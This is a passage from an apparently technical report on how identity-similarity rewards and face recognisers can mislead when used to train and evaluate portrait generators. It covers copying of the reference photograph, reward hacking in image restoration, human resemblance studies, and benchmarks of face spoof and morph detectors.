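The run trained with the ArcFace loss has by far the best ArcFace angle and the worst landmark error. An angle of 38.42° corresponds to a similarity score of about 0.78, and 42.45° to about 0.74. Image quality was also worse on three measures. The run probably kept the structure loss, since the comparison was meant to change one component at a time. Whether or not it did, adding the ArcFace loss made landmark positions less accurate, because the error was higher than with the restoration loss alone and higher than with the restoration and structure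 losses together.

The difference is too large to dismiss as chance. When Li and colleagues trained their final model on three random sets of 600 photographs, the landmark error had a standard deviation of 0.023. The ArcFace run's error differs from the final model's by 0.145, about six times that standard deviation.

They call the effect metric leakage, meaning that once a loss contains the metric, a better value no longer shows a better result. They therefore use ArcFace only for evaluation. They attribute the effect to ArcFace having learned to ignore lighting, pose and texture, which a restored photograph has to reproduce. The equal weighting of the losses may also have contributed, through a simpler mechanism. If the ArcFace loss affected training more strongly than the CLIP loss, the other losses had less influence on the result.

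Landmark error reflects expression as well as likeness, so a restored face with the wrong expression has misplaced landmarks even if it looks like the right person. Li and colleagues did no human study, so some viewers might have found the ArcFace version a better likeness despite its lower image quality.

*DiffusionReward* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) improved existing restoration models without using a face recogniser in training. Its losses compared the result with the original photograph and rewarded pictures that a model of human preferences scored highly. On OSEDiff, one of the starting models, the ArcFace angle fell from 46.2° to 38.4°, almost exactly the change that Li and colleagues obtained by adding an ArcFace loss to the restoration loss. But with *DiffusionReward*, the landmark error fell too, from 2.887 to 2.406.

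Both experiments used test pictures from the same collection of celebrity photographs but damaged and processed them differently. The ArcFace angle improved by about 8° in both, but the landmark error was 17% lower in one and slightly higher in the other. How well a better score indicates a more accurate face thus depends on whether the training optimized that score.

### When a held-out recogniser misses the error

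An experiment in face swapping suggests that a second recogniser can miss the same kind of error. In 2021, Kim and colleagues trained their Smooth-Swap generator with either ArcFace or their own identity model, which they designed to preserve more information about age and face shape. They also tried two weights for the identity loss. They measured how far each swapped face was from the intended person using a recogniser trained on the VGGFace2 collection, which they had not used as the reward, and estimated errors in shape and expression using a 3D face model. Lower values are better in every column.

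| Identity model used in training | Weight of identity loss | VGG distance | Shape error | Expression error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 1 | 103.8 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| ArcFace | 4 | 98.1 | 0.684 | 0.914 |
| Kim and colleagues' own | 1 | 107.1 | 0.610 | 0.669 |
| Kim and colleagues' own | 4 | 101.7 | 0.565 | 0.722 |

At the higher weight, the generator trained with ArcFace did better on the held-out VGG recogniser than the one trained with Kim and colleagues' model (98.1 against 101.7), but its shape error was considerably larger (0.684 against 0.565). There is no obvious reason why the VGG recogniser's scores would be biased towards ArcFace. If anything, they should be biased towards Kim and colleagues' model, which was also trained on VGGFace2 photographs.

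Raising the weight of the identity loss from 1 to 4 improved the VGG distance by about the same amount with either identity model, 5.7 with ArcFace and 5.4 with Kim and colleagues' model. The shape error also fell with their model, but not with ArcFace. With ArcFace, a relative measure that also accounts for the face being replaced improved slightly, from 0.460 to 0.441. This suggests that the stronger ArcFace loss moved the shape away from the old face without bringing it closer to the new one.

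A swapped face should keep the expression of the face it replaces. With ArcFace at the higher weight, the expression error rose to 0.914, the highest of all the methods in the paper's comparison. The generator may have copied the expression from the photograph that supplied the identity, but general distortion of the face could also produce a large error.

Kim and colleagues attribute the results to the smoothness of the embedding. ArcFace's clusters have gaps between them, so the embedding can jump as one face gradually changes into another, and its gradients may then point the generator in the wrong direction. To measure smoothness, they averaged the embeddings of two faces and found the nearest embedding of a real photograph. The distance from the average to that embedding, relative to the distance between the two faces, was 0.38 for ArcFace and 0.135 for their own model. The generator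 trained with ArcFace also learned slowly, barely changing the identity during the first 400,000 of 800,000 training steps.

Smoothness could explain why the generator failed to learn the right shape, but not why the VGG recogniser scored the result higher. Both recognisers probably learned to ignore much of face shape, so a face with the right eyes and the wrong jaw can score well on both. Kim and colleagues do not make this argument, but it would also explain InSwapper's high scores on both ArcFace and AdaFace.

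Some of the gain on the VGG recogniser may be real, since the eyes, nose and mouth may have improved while the outline did not. Kim and colleagues also measured shape errors with a learned 3D model, which makes errors of its own. Even so, a gain that transfers in full to a second recogniser can leave a large, visible feature of the face uncorrected.

### Adding other rewards

If one reward leaves something out, developers can add another that measures it. Chen and colleagues did this in ID-Aligner, which trains generators to make portraits from a reference photograph and a written prompt. Besides the similarity reward, they used two rewards for appearance. One came from a model trained on people's choices between pairs of pictures. The other came from a model trained to tell natural bodies from distorted ones. They made the distorted examples by twisting the poses of people in photographs.

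The appearance rewards corrected faults that the recogniser could not detect because it receives only the cropped face. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, training with the identity reward alone improved the face but left the hands distorted, and adding the appearance rewards fixed the hands.

Face similarity rose from 0.739 to 0.800 on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.512 to 0.619 on SDXL, a larger one. Chen and colleagues don't name a separate recogniser for the evaluation, so these scores may come from the same model as the reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, similarity to the reference also rose when measured with two general-purpose image models, from 0.684 to 0.727 with CLIP and from 0.586 to 0.606 with DINO.

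Meanwhile, the pictures followed the written prompts less closely, with scores falling from 22.0 to 20.6 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 24.5 to 23.7 on SDXL. Chen and colleagues say that a model forced to focus on identity inevitably follows the prompt somewhat less closely. Copying would produce the same pattern, because a picture that reproduces more of the reference photograph is closer to it on every measure and has less room for what the prompt describes. The appearance rewards would not prevent copying, since a copy of an attractive photograph is also attractive.

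A small user study suggests that part of the gain is true likeness. Ten people compared pictures from four methods and voted for those that most resembled the reference face. ID-Aligner beat IP-Adapter, the method it had started from, but came second to InstantID, which also had the highest similarity score on SDXL. The vote doesn't isolate the effect of the identity reward, however, because the voters saw a version trained with all the rewards, and better-looking pictures may attract votes for resemblance, as they apparently did in the MYSTIQUE study.

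### Rewards learned from human comparisons

The preference model in *DiffusionReward* shows how a reward based on human judgement can fail. It scores the quality of a restored face rather than its identity, but the way it failed is relevant to any learned measure of likeness.

To train a reward model, Wu and colleagues damaged 19,590 face photographs and restored each with three existing methods. Each original and its three restorations formed six pairs, or 117,540 in all. Three people chose the better image in 3,600 pairs. A simpler program learned from their choices and labelled the remaining pairs of restorations using six standard quality measures. Originals always counted as better than their restorations. The reward model agreed with human choices on 88% of 360 test pairs, compared with 63% for the general-purpose preference model it was built from.

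Despite that agreement, restoration models trained on the reward learned to exploit it. Wu and colleagues describe two styles of reward hacking. In one, all the faces took on the same painterly look, with sharp features but little realism. In the other, the faces had repeated skin patterns and blemishes such as acne marks, or looked subtly unnatural because they were too smooth.

The blemishes may have come from the labelling instructions. Wu and colleagues had asked people to prefer rich, natural skin detail to overly smooth skin. Among ordinary restorations, more skin texture usually means a better picture. A generator that keeps adding texture to raise its reward eventually passes the point where this holds, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. Both styles, unlike adversarial noise, would be obvious to a developer who looked at the pictures.

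Their remedy is to keep training the reward model along with the generator. After every ten training steps, the generator restores a batch of faces, and the reward model learns to prefer the original photographs. For an original with score *s* and its restoration with score *ŝ*, the reward model minimizes

$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+e^{\hat s}}$$

If the generator has started to add acne marks, they appear in the restorations but mostly not in the originals, so the reward model learns to give faces with these marks lower scores. The generator must then raise its score another way, ideally by making more realistic faces.

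Wu and colleagues tested this on two restoration models. DiffBIR had an aesthetic score of 5.66 when trained without a reward. A fixed reward lowered the score to 5.61, while an updated reward raised it to 5.85. On OSEDiff, the fixed reward raised the score from 5.78 to 5.89, and the updated reward raised it further to 5.95. Updating the reward also removed the acne marks in the example shown in the paper. A separate program, not human raters, predicted the aesthetic scores.

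The reward mainly improved the appearance of the pictures, while the improvement in face geometry came mostly from the losses that compared each result with the original photograph. On DiffBIR, training without the reward model achieved about three quarters of the reduction in landmark error. On OSEDiff, landmark error was lowest without the reward.

This remedy is hard to transfer to identity rewards. In restoration, the original photograph is the correct answer, so training can always treat it as the better picture. When a generator makes a new portrait of someone laughing on a beach, there may be no original to compare it with. A developer could train the recogniser to score generated portraits lower than real ones, but the recogniser might then learn to detect generated images in general and give lower scores to good likenesses as well as bad ones.

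### Watching the score during training

IPRO's short training run may have limited reward hacking. Shen and colleagues trained the published version for only 100 steps, but they show the reward on the training videos over 200 steps, and it was still rising steadily at the end. A developer can't use a curve like this to decide when to stop, because true quality may already be falling, as it did in the language-model experiments of Gao and colleagues.

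A developer could also record, at regular intervals, a held-out recogniser's score, similarity to other photographs of the person, and landmark or jawline errors. If one of these stops improving while the reward keeps rising, further training may no longer be adding likeness.

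## Independent checks: other photographs and human judges

Researchers can compare a generator's output with photographs of the person that the generator never received, and they can ask people whether the output looks like that person. Both checks can help show how much of a score gain is likeness.

### Scoring against a second photograph

MultiID-Bench, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, has 435 test cases, each based on a real photograph of one to four people. The generator receives a written description of that photograph and a different photograph of each person as a reference, and must produce a picture that fits the description. The original photograph, which the generator was not given, serves as the second photograph for scoring.

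Xu and colleagues score each output against both photographs, averaging the cosines from ArcFace, FaceNet and AdaFace. With θ as the angle between two embeddings, the copying index described earlier is

$$M=\frac{\theta(\text{output, second})-\theta(\text{output, reference})}{\theta(\text{second, reference})}$$

In the single-person cases, the two real photographs have an average similarity of 0.521, which corresponds to an angle of 58.6°. InstantID's output scores 0.734 against the reference (42.8°) and 0.464 against the second photograph (62.4°). The index is therefore (62.4 − 42.8)/58.6, or 0.33. The published figure is 0.337, presumably because Xu and colleagues calculate the index for each picture before averaging.

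| Generator | Similarity to reference | Similarity to second photograph | Copying index |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.141 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.475 | 0.365 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o | 0.579 | 0.425 | 0.178 |
| UMO | 0.732 | 0.458 | 0.359 |
| InstantID | 0.734 | 0.464 | 0.337 |
| WithAnyone | 0.578 | 0.460 | 0.144 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.999 |

InstantID scores 0.156 higher than WithAnyone, Xu and colleagues' own generator, on similarity to the reference photograph, but only 0.004 higher on similarity to the second photograph. Almost all of its lead therefore depends on the choice of photograph. Most of the other generators lie close to a single curve along which higher similarity comes with more copying.

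A generator can get a low copying index by failing to capture the person's likeness. A picture of a stranger is about equally far from both photographs, so its index is near zero. When Xu and colleagues trained their model on only about 70,000 portraits, the index fell to 0.027, but similarity to the second photograph was just 0.224. They therefore rank single-person generators on copying only if similarity to the second photograph is above 0.40.

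The second photograph also has to be new to the generator. On pictures of three or four people, GPT-4o scored 0.484 against the references and 0.445 against the second photograph, with an index of 0.048. This apparently near-ideal index may reflect prior exposure, because many of these pictures come from television series that GPT-4o may have seen in training. In one case it drew a character from the series who was not in any of the references.

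### From UNO to UMO

The table includes a generator before and after training with an identity reward. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UMO*, used the cosine between the output and the reference as a reward. When a picture contains several people, their program first pairs the generated faces with the references so that the total similarity is as high as possible. With *M* references and *N* generated faces, the reward is

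$$R=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{M}w_{jk}\cos(\hat{\mathbf e}_j,\mathbf e_k)$$

where *w* is +1 for a matched pair and −1 for any other. The negative terms discourage the generator from blending two people's faces.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues trained two generators this way, UNO and OmniGen2, and the public release of *UMO* includes a demonstration of each. Xu and colleagues don't say which version they tested, but another of their tests suggests it was the UNO one. In that test, a vision-language model rated how well each generator followed the prompt and preserved the person. UMO scored 6.79 out of 10, close to UNO's 7.04 and well below OmniGen2's 8.34. In Cheng, Wu and colleagues' own experiments, the reward hardly changed this kind of rating for either generator, so UMO's score should be close to that of the generator it was trained from.

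If the tested version was UNO, training raised similarity to the reference by 0.304 and to the second photograph by 0.154, so about half of the gain carried over. If it was OmniGen2, the gains were 0.257 and 0.093, so just over a third carried over.

Nearly all of this improvement probably comes from the reward, not the additional training pictures. When Cheng, Wu and colleagues trained UNO on the same data without the reward, its similarity score in pictures with several subjects, measured against the references, rose only from 31.8 to 33.9 on a scale of 100, compared with 69.1 with the reward.

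### Why the remaining half could still be adversarial

Since half of the gain carried over, it might seem that half of it was likeness. A simplified model shows why that doesn't follow. Suppose the embedding of each photograph combines a part **p**, which all photographs of the person share, with a part **q**, which is peculiar to that photograph:

$$\mathbf e=\sqrt{\rho}\,\mathbf p+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\mathbf q$$

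All these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Two photographs of the person then have a similarity of ρ, so ρ is 0.521 here. If an output contains an amount *a* of **p** and an amount *b* of the reference's **q**, its scores are

$$s_{\text{second}}=\sqrt{\rho}\,a,\qquad s_{\text{ref}}=\sqrt{\rho}\,a+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,b$$

The score against the second photograph depends only on the shared part, and the gap between the two scores depends only on what is peculiar to the reference. Applying this to the averages in the table gives the following amounts:

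| Generator | Shared part, *a* | Part peculiar to the reference, *b* |
|---|---|---|
| UNO | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| UMO | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| WithAnyone | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.72 | 0.69 |

From UNO to UMO, the two amounts rise almost equally, by 0.21 and 0.22. The reference photograph also contains them in nearly equal proportions. On average, then, training moved the outputs' embeddings almost straight toward the reference's embedding, the direction that raises the reward fastest.

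Any movement in that direction carries over to the second photograph at a rate of about 0.52, whatever caused it. The cause could be a better likeness combined with a copied pose, or an adversarial pattern that makes the recogniser respond as it would to the reference. The observed rate of 0.51 fits both explanations. Comparing with a second photograph removes the benefit of copying the reference's peculiarities, but recognisers still score what remains.

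Using three recognisers gives some protection against a gain limited to the one in the reward. Cheng, Wu and colleagues don't name that recogniser, so it could be one of the three. If only its score had changed, it would have had to rise by 0.912 to raise the average by 0.304. But assuming UNO started at about 0.43 on each recogniser, no score could have risen by more than about 0.57. At least a third of the gain must therefore have appeared on recognisers other than the one in the reward. That part could still come from adversarial features that the recognisers share.

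### Training on different photographs of the same person

Xu and colleagues trace copying to a common training method in which a generator receives a photograph and has to reproduce it, which makes copying the easiest way to succeed. In one phase of WithAnyone's training, they replaced half of the examples with pairs of photographs of the same person. The generator received one and had to produce the other. The identity loss compares the output with the second photograph, not the first.

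They also trained a version without this phase and tested both on pictures of two people. The paired examples lowered similarity to the reference from 0.625 to 0.551 but barely changed similarity to the second photograph, which went from 0.406 to 0.405. The 0.074 drop therefore almost certainly came from reduced copying. A gap of 0.146 between the two scores remained.

*AnyPhoto* uses the same idea. During training, it gradually raises the chance of replacing the reference with another photograph of the same person, from zero to one half. It also blurs the reference face or shifts its colours so that copying pixels helps the generator less. It reports higher identity similarity and less copying on MultiID-Bench, even though it trains with an ArcFace loss. An identity reward therefore doesn't have to lead to heavy copying. Much depends on whether the generator can score well by reproducing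 the photograph it received.

### Using more than two photographs

Topal, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-LoRA*, criticize earlier studies for evaluating a generator on the same image used to adapt it to a person, which inflates the scores. They propose a measure called Robust Face Similarity (R-FaceSim) and a test collection that includes 98 photographs of 16 people. Each person appears in 4 to 10 of these photographs in different poses, so a generator can't do well on the collection just by repeating the pose of one reference.

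However, each person wears the same clothes in front of the same background throughout the collection. Their photographs probably also share lighting, hairstyle and make-up, so a generator that copies these could still score well against every photograph of that person. Photographs from different days would be a stricter test.

The September 2026 benchmark by Ren and colleagues covers about 300 people and compares outputs with an anchor, the averaged embedding of several photographs. In the simplified model, with ρ = 0.521 and an anchor made from ten photographs, an exact copy of one of them would score 0.75 and a new real photograph of the person would score 0.69. Copying would therefore score only 0.06 higher than a new photograph, compared with 0.48 higher when the anchor is a single photograph.

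By the same calculation, an embedding with only the shared part **p** would score 0.96, far more than a real photograph does. The highest scores therefore go to outputs whose embeddings are most typical of the person, which are not necessarily the outputs people would find most lifelike.

Ren and colleagues tested their company's product, Phota, on top of other companies' image generators. When generating new scenes, GPT-Image-2 scored 0.64 on its own and 0.78 with Phota. A vision-language model rated both about equally on following instructions. They take this as evidence that Phota does not simply reproduce the person's appearance in the references.

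But Phota builds its profile of a person from the same photographs used in the anchor, whereas GPT-Image-2 received a single reference. Phota therefore has more information about the person and is scored against photographs it has already used. Averaging reduces the benefit of copying any one of them, but testing how well the gain carries over to new photographs would require ones that no generator received.

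In the benchmark, errors also accumulated over repeated edits, which a test of single pictures would not detect. Over four successive edits of the same picture, the score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 with GPT-Image-2 and from about 0.79 to 0.70 with Phota.

### "Same person" and "looks similar"

Whether two photographs show the same person has a correct answer, while how similar two faces look is a matter of judgement. Identical twins are different people who look very much alike, and one person may look quite different in photographs taken at 20 and 70. Recognisers are trained only to tell whether two photographs show the same person, but people who want a portrait of someone also care how similar it looks.

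Recognisers can do better than people who don't know the person, as they did on the unaltered pairs in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. So when strangers reject a picture that a recogniser accepts, the strangers may be wrong.

A single similarity score also can't show whether a portrait looks more like someone else. A generated portrait might score 0.60 against the intended man but 0.65 against his brother, and a developer who checked only the first number would miss the closer match. *Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the generated picture to search a gallery of similar individuals and checking whether photographs of the right one come first.

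One test used real photographs of cows, zebras and other animals to see which models suit this task. CLIP gave photographs of the same animal an average similarity of 0.925, but scored only 0.485 at ranking them ahead of photographs of other animals, where 1 is perfect. MiewID, a model trained to tell individual animals apart, gave a lower average similarity of 0.647 but scored 0.803 at ranking. A model's average similarity for the same animal is therefore a poor guide to how well it separates individuals.

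Kilrain and colleagues did not test human faces. A version of their test for faces could use relatives and known lookalikes, and would detect a generator that produces a generic face of roughly the right age, sex and colouring. A recogniser would still do the ranking, so a shared adversarial feature could put the right person first even if the generated face did not visibly resemble them.

### Measuring resemblance with people

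In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim asked people to judge resemblance. They made two edited versions of each of 480 photographs, which showed 120 people. Every edit changed 3 to 15 of 20 attributes, such as jaw width, eye shape and hair length. Each of 78 participants completed 120 trials, choosing which edited version looked more like the original. The researchers kept 8,880 of these answers. Another 611 people compared one attribute at a time.

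The AlignFace model was trained on these answers. It estimates how much two faces differ in each attribute, then adds up the effects of those differences on overall resemblance. An effect need not be proportional to the size of the difference. On triplets held out of training, the model agreed with the human judges 87.0% of the time. The table shows how much less often other measures agreed with them.

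| Measure | What it is | Percentage points below AlignFace |
|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | Learned measure of image similarity | 6.6 |
| CLIP | General-purpose image and text model | 7.9 |
| ArcFace | Face recogniser | 11.9 |
| CosFace | Face recogniser | 14.5 |
| FaceNet | Face recogniser | 17.1 |
| SSIM | Formula comparing local image structure | 17.1 |
| PSNR | Formula comparing pixels | 18.5 |

All three recognisers did significantly worse than AlignFace, while DreamSim and CLIP did not differ significantly from it. FaceNet was no better than SSIM, a 2004 formula not designed for faces. ArcFace agreed with human judges about 75% of the time, a little more than in the PerFace study, which compared faces of different people.

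The order among the other measures is less certain. Their results differ by multiples of about 1.3 percentage points, which suggests a test set of about 76 triplets. If so, the results for CLIP and ArcFace differ by only three triplets.

Some of the disagreement between recognisers and people is also desirable. When participants judged faces from their own ethnic group, hair length influenced their choices more than any other attribute. A recogniser should mostly ignore hair length, because a person can change it. The participants had to say which face looked more similar, not which was more likely to be the same person, and the answers can differ.

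The other strong influences were face proportions and forehead height. These matter more for identity rewards, because a generator that gets them wrong produces a worse likeness even if its score barely changes. MYSTIQUE's jawline measurements and the shape errors in the Smooth-Swap experiments suggest the same weakness.

All three pictures in a triplet come from one photograph, so the participants never compared a person in different poses or under different lighting, the comparison that matters most for detecting copying. A measure could do well on these triplets and still score a generator higher for copying its reference. AlignFace would presumably give an exact copy the highest possible similarity. It may be a good check for small edits, but these results don't show that it can replace human judges for newly generated portraits.

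### Human ratings of generated faces

Xu and colleagues compared recogniser scores with human rankings of generated faces. Ten participants ranked the outputs of five generators in 230 test cases. They saw the second photograph and had to judge resemblance to it while ignoring image quality. They also ranked the outputs by how much each looked like a direct copy of a reference.

Rankings by identity score and by human judgement had a correlation of only 0.33, and Kendall's τ, another measure from the same study, was 0.24. Leaving ties aside, the score matched the participants' choice of the better of two pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For copying, the correlation was 0.44 and the agreement was about 67%.

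These figures probably understate how well the score separates good likenesses from bad ones in general. All five generators are designed to preserve identity, and candidates of similar quality are harder to rank. Inconsistent human rankings would also lower the correlation. But developers often have to choose between similar candidates, and a small advantage in the score is then weak evidence of a better likeness.

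Vision-language models are not yet an obvious substitute for the participants. Xu and colleagues prompted one to rate only how well facial identity matched the reference, ignoring hairstyle, clothing, background and pose. It gave the image editor FLUX.1 Kontext 8.60 out of 10 and InstantID 5.49, but the recognisers scored InstantID higher against the second photograph, at 0.464 compared with 0.324 for FLUX.1 Kontext. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models have trouble telling individuals apart and respond instead to pose, expression and background.

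Human ratings also support UMO. In *Scaling Multi-Identity Consistency for Image Customization via Multi-to-Multi Matching Paradigm* (2026), the later conference version of that work, experts and non-experts rated images on identity, prompt following and appearance. They rated UMO above its starting generators on every criterion, with the largest improvement in identity, so people can see at least some of the score gain. As with the IPRO volunteers, the ratings don't show how much of that gain people would still see if they compared the images with a different photograph of the same person.

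### Where human judges are unreliable

Judges disagree about resemblance. In the AlignFace study, their agreement was 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With two roughly equally common answers, this means two randomly chosen judges agreed about 80% of the time. It also implies that a single judge sided with the majority in at most about 89% of cases, so AlignFace's 87.0% is close to what one person achieves. The researchers excluded triplets on which the judges were nearly evenly split, so the harder comparisons are missing.

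Agreement among judges varied by attribute, from 0.74 for hair length, which a haircut can change, to 0.46 for the distance between the pupils, a subtle proportion that may matter to likeness.

The choice of judges also matters. *AlignFace* analysed White and Asian participants' judgements of own-group and other-group faces separately. Participants paid more attention to face proportions and forehead height in own-group faces, and more to skin colour and cheek shape in other-group faces. Panels drawn from different groups could therefore prefer different generators. The model also agreed better with participants' judgements of own-group faces, so learning from human answers doesn't remove the problem.

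The form of the test also affects people's answers. Participants in the AlignFace study treated the two options differently, which the researchers attributed to a bias toward one side of the screen. Randomly swapping the pictures' positions can balance this out across a study, but it doesn't make an individual answer more reliable. In the MYSTIQUE study, people also tended to judge cleaner pictures as better likenesses, so researchers need to match outputs for sharpness and resolution, or at least measure the effect.

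Judges who know the subject are harder to find. Ren and colleagues recruited ten people as subjects and collected about 1,000 comparisons from them and people who knew them. The judges did not know which generator had made each picture, and they ranked the two versions of Phota first. They had seen the person for years, so a picture that copied a single photograph should have been less likely to impress them.

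However, Ren and colleagues asked for one overall preference that combined likeness, image quality and how well the picture followed the instructions, so a generator could win with a sharper picture or a better composition. The result shows that people who knew the subjects liked Phota's pictures, but it doesn't show how much of Phota's higher recognition score they saw as a better likeness. Asking the same judges a separate question about likeness could have measured that.

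## Spoofing tests and evidence from systems in use

A recogniser can match a face correctly and still let in the wrong person. If somebody holds a photograph of a bank's customer up to a camera, the similarity score is correctly high because the photograph shows the customer's face. But the score doesn't measure whether the customer is there, which the bank also needs to know.

This is a presentation attack, or spoof. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 defines it as presenting an artefact, or human features, to a biometric sensor in order to interfere with the system's policy. The artefact may be a print, a screen or a mask. Kilany and Mahfouz list spoofing separately from adversarial noise, and the two call for different remedies. A better recogniser should be harder to fool with adversarial features, but it may accept a good print more reliably, because the print does look like the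 person. (The printed adversarial patterns described earlier combine the two.)

Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, lists separate benchmarks for verification ("Same person or not?"), spoof detection ("Subversive photo?") and detecting blended faces ("Two people in one face?"). Operators usually detect spoofs with a second model that works alongside the recogniser. A developer might add a similar model to an identity reward, so tests of spoof detectors give some idea of how much it would help.

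### What detectors look for and how testers score them

Early spoof detectors looked for unnatural textures, frequency patterns and motion, according to *DINOFAS* (2026). Most newer ones are neural networks that learn from labelled examples of real and fake presentations. *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) describes some that also learn to estimate depth, because a print is flat, or to find the slight colour changes that a heartbeat causes in skin. Passive detectors only analyse the picture or video, while active ones ask the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some devices have extra sensors, such as near-infrared cameras.

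ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates. Suppose a detector gives each sample a score, with higher scores for likely attacks, and flags every sample that reaches a threshold *T*. With scores *p*ᵢ for *P* attacks and *b*ᵢ for *N* genuine presentations, the rates are

$$\text{APCER}(T)=\frac{\#\{i: p_i<T\}}{P},\qquad \text{BPCER}(T)=\frac{\#\{i: b_i\ge T\}}{N}$$

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the detector misses. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it wrongly flags as attacks. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more genuine users.

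Neither rate measures how often an impersonator gets in, because an attack that spoof detection misses must still match the target on the recogniser. A mask that resembles nobody in particular will usually fail to match.

### NIST's test of 82 detectors

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) tested 82 passive detectors from 45 developers in early 2023. The test used about 20,000 attack samples of nine types and 21,000 genuine samples, mostly still photographs. The report names only the attack types that several developers detected well. The table gives miss rates for impersonation attacks when each detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs. The last column shows results for one detector, from the company ID R&D, that ranked in the top ten in every row.

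| Attack | Best detector | Tenth best | ID R&D detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Print or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 42% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% | 10% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% | 42% |

The ID R&D detector caught every ordinary print and screen but missed 42% of two other types. An average across all attacks would hide this difference, and it would depend on how many samples of each type the testers included. Tightening the detector's threshold enough to cut its misses on type 1 from 10% to 1% would raise the share of genuine photographs it flags from 1% to 8.2%.

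The table doesn't directly measure the effect of unfamiliar attacks. The undisclosed types are harder partly because NIST disclosed the easier ones. Public sources described all nine types, so developers could have trained on any of them. Ngan and colleagues don't report which developers trained on which types.

The zoomed-in test is more revealing because it hides the edge of the paper or tablet and the hands holding it, which the camera usually sees in the ordinary version. Every detector made more errors in the zoomed-in test. One from the company Alice Biometrics had caught every attack in the ordinary version but fell out of the top ten in the zoomed-in one, where the tenth-best detector missed 6% of attacks. Some detectors had evidently relied on the surroundings as well as the face.

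Performance also depended on a detector's purpose. Some developers submitted separate functions for detecting impersonation and evasion, and NIST tested both on the same 207 photographs of silicone masks. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the impersonation function of one detector from CyberLink missed about 1% of the masks, while its evasion function missed 60%. Ngan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that developers may have aimed the functions at particular kinds of attack.

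The summed scores of four of the more accurate detectors outperformed the best single detector on every type of impersonation attack and most types of evasion. The detectors must therefore have made partly different mistakes, which is also why a held-out recogniser is used to check a generator.

### Tests with volunteers and phones

NIST's test used stored pictures, while the US Department of Homeland Security has tested complete systems with volunteers and smartphones. An earlier round involved 660 people and more than 1,200 attacks on six active and 15 passive systems, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*. Four systems stopped every attack. The median system missed 2% of attacks that used prints or screens, and the worst missed 88%. Error rates for both attacks and genuine users also varied significantly with the type of phone.

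The department ran a new round in 2025 and set a target for each measure. Only one of 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for missed attacks, and two others came close, as Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reported in March 2026. The one that passed, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks and flagged fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three of six active systems met the standard for missed attacks. One of them stopped every attack but flagged about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

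The two rounds show that many products still miss too many attacks for the department's purposes, even though the best work well. The rounds had different entrants, so they don't show whether detectors are improving. The department published the results without naming the companies. Several have since identified themselves, and a company with a good result has more reason to do so. But Aware also disclosed that its passive system, like all the others except one, failed the standard for missed attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Aware reveals double results in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*.

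### Attacks and cameras missing from training

Researchers often train and test a spoof detector on different parts of one dataset, which share cameras, lighting and types of fake. Detectors do well on such tests but considerably worse on other datasets, according to *DINOFAS*. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026) also describes significant drops in performance with unfamiliar attacks, cameras or surroundings, and compares general-purpose image models under these conditions.

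The likely reason is the one Ilyas and colleagues gave for non-robust features. Training rewards any regularity that separates real from fake in the training pictures. If most of the fakes come from one printer, its dot pattern is enough to identify them, and if they come from one camera, the camera's noise may be enough. Neither cue helps identify fakes from a different printer or camera.

Researchers have tried several ways to make spoof detectors work in new settings and against new fakes. Domain adaptation adjusts the detector using samples from the new setting. Domain generalization works without such samples by training on several collections and favouring features that work on all of them. Other methods model only real faces and treat anything unusual as suspect, so they do not need examples of every fake. These methods have made substantial progress, but most still depend on familiar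 attacks or on features that stay the same across settings, according to *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* (2026). New kinds of fake also continue to appear. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025) presents a collection of nylon mask attacks for testing how well detectors generalize.

The clearest official figures on the cost of unfamiliarity come from detectors of face morphs.

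### One photograph that matches two people

A face morph blends the faces of two or more people into one photograph. If a passport office accepts it, each of them may be able to travel on the same passport. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that a border guard is likely to see a resemblance between the traveller and the morph, and that a recogniser will similarly score the match high enough to accept it. A morph therefore carries some true likeness of each person, unlike a picture with an adversarial feature, but the recogniser wrongly accepts that partial likeness as proof of identity.

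The simplified model of embeddings from the previous section shows why better recognition doesn't solve this. Two photographs of one person have a similarity of ρ. Suppose the morph contains the characteristic parts of both people in equal amounts, and that those parts have a similarity of *c* to each other. The morph's score against a new photograph of either person is then

$$s=\rho\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

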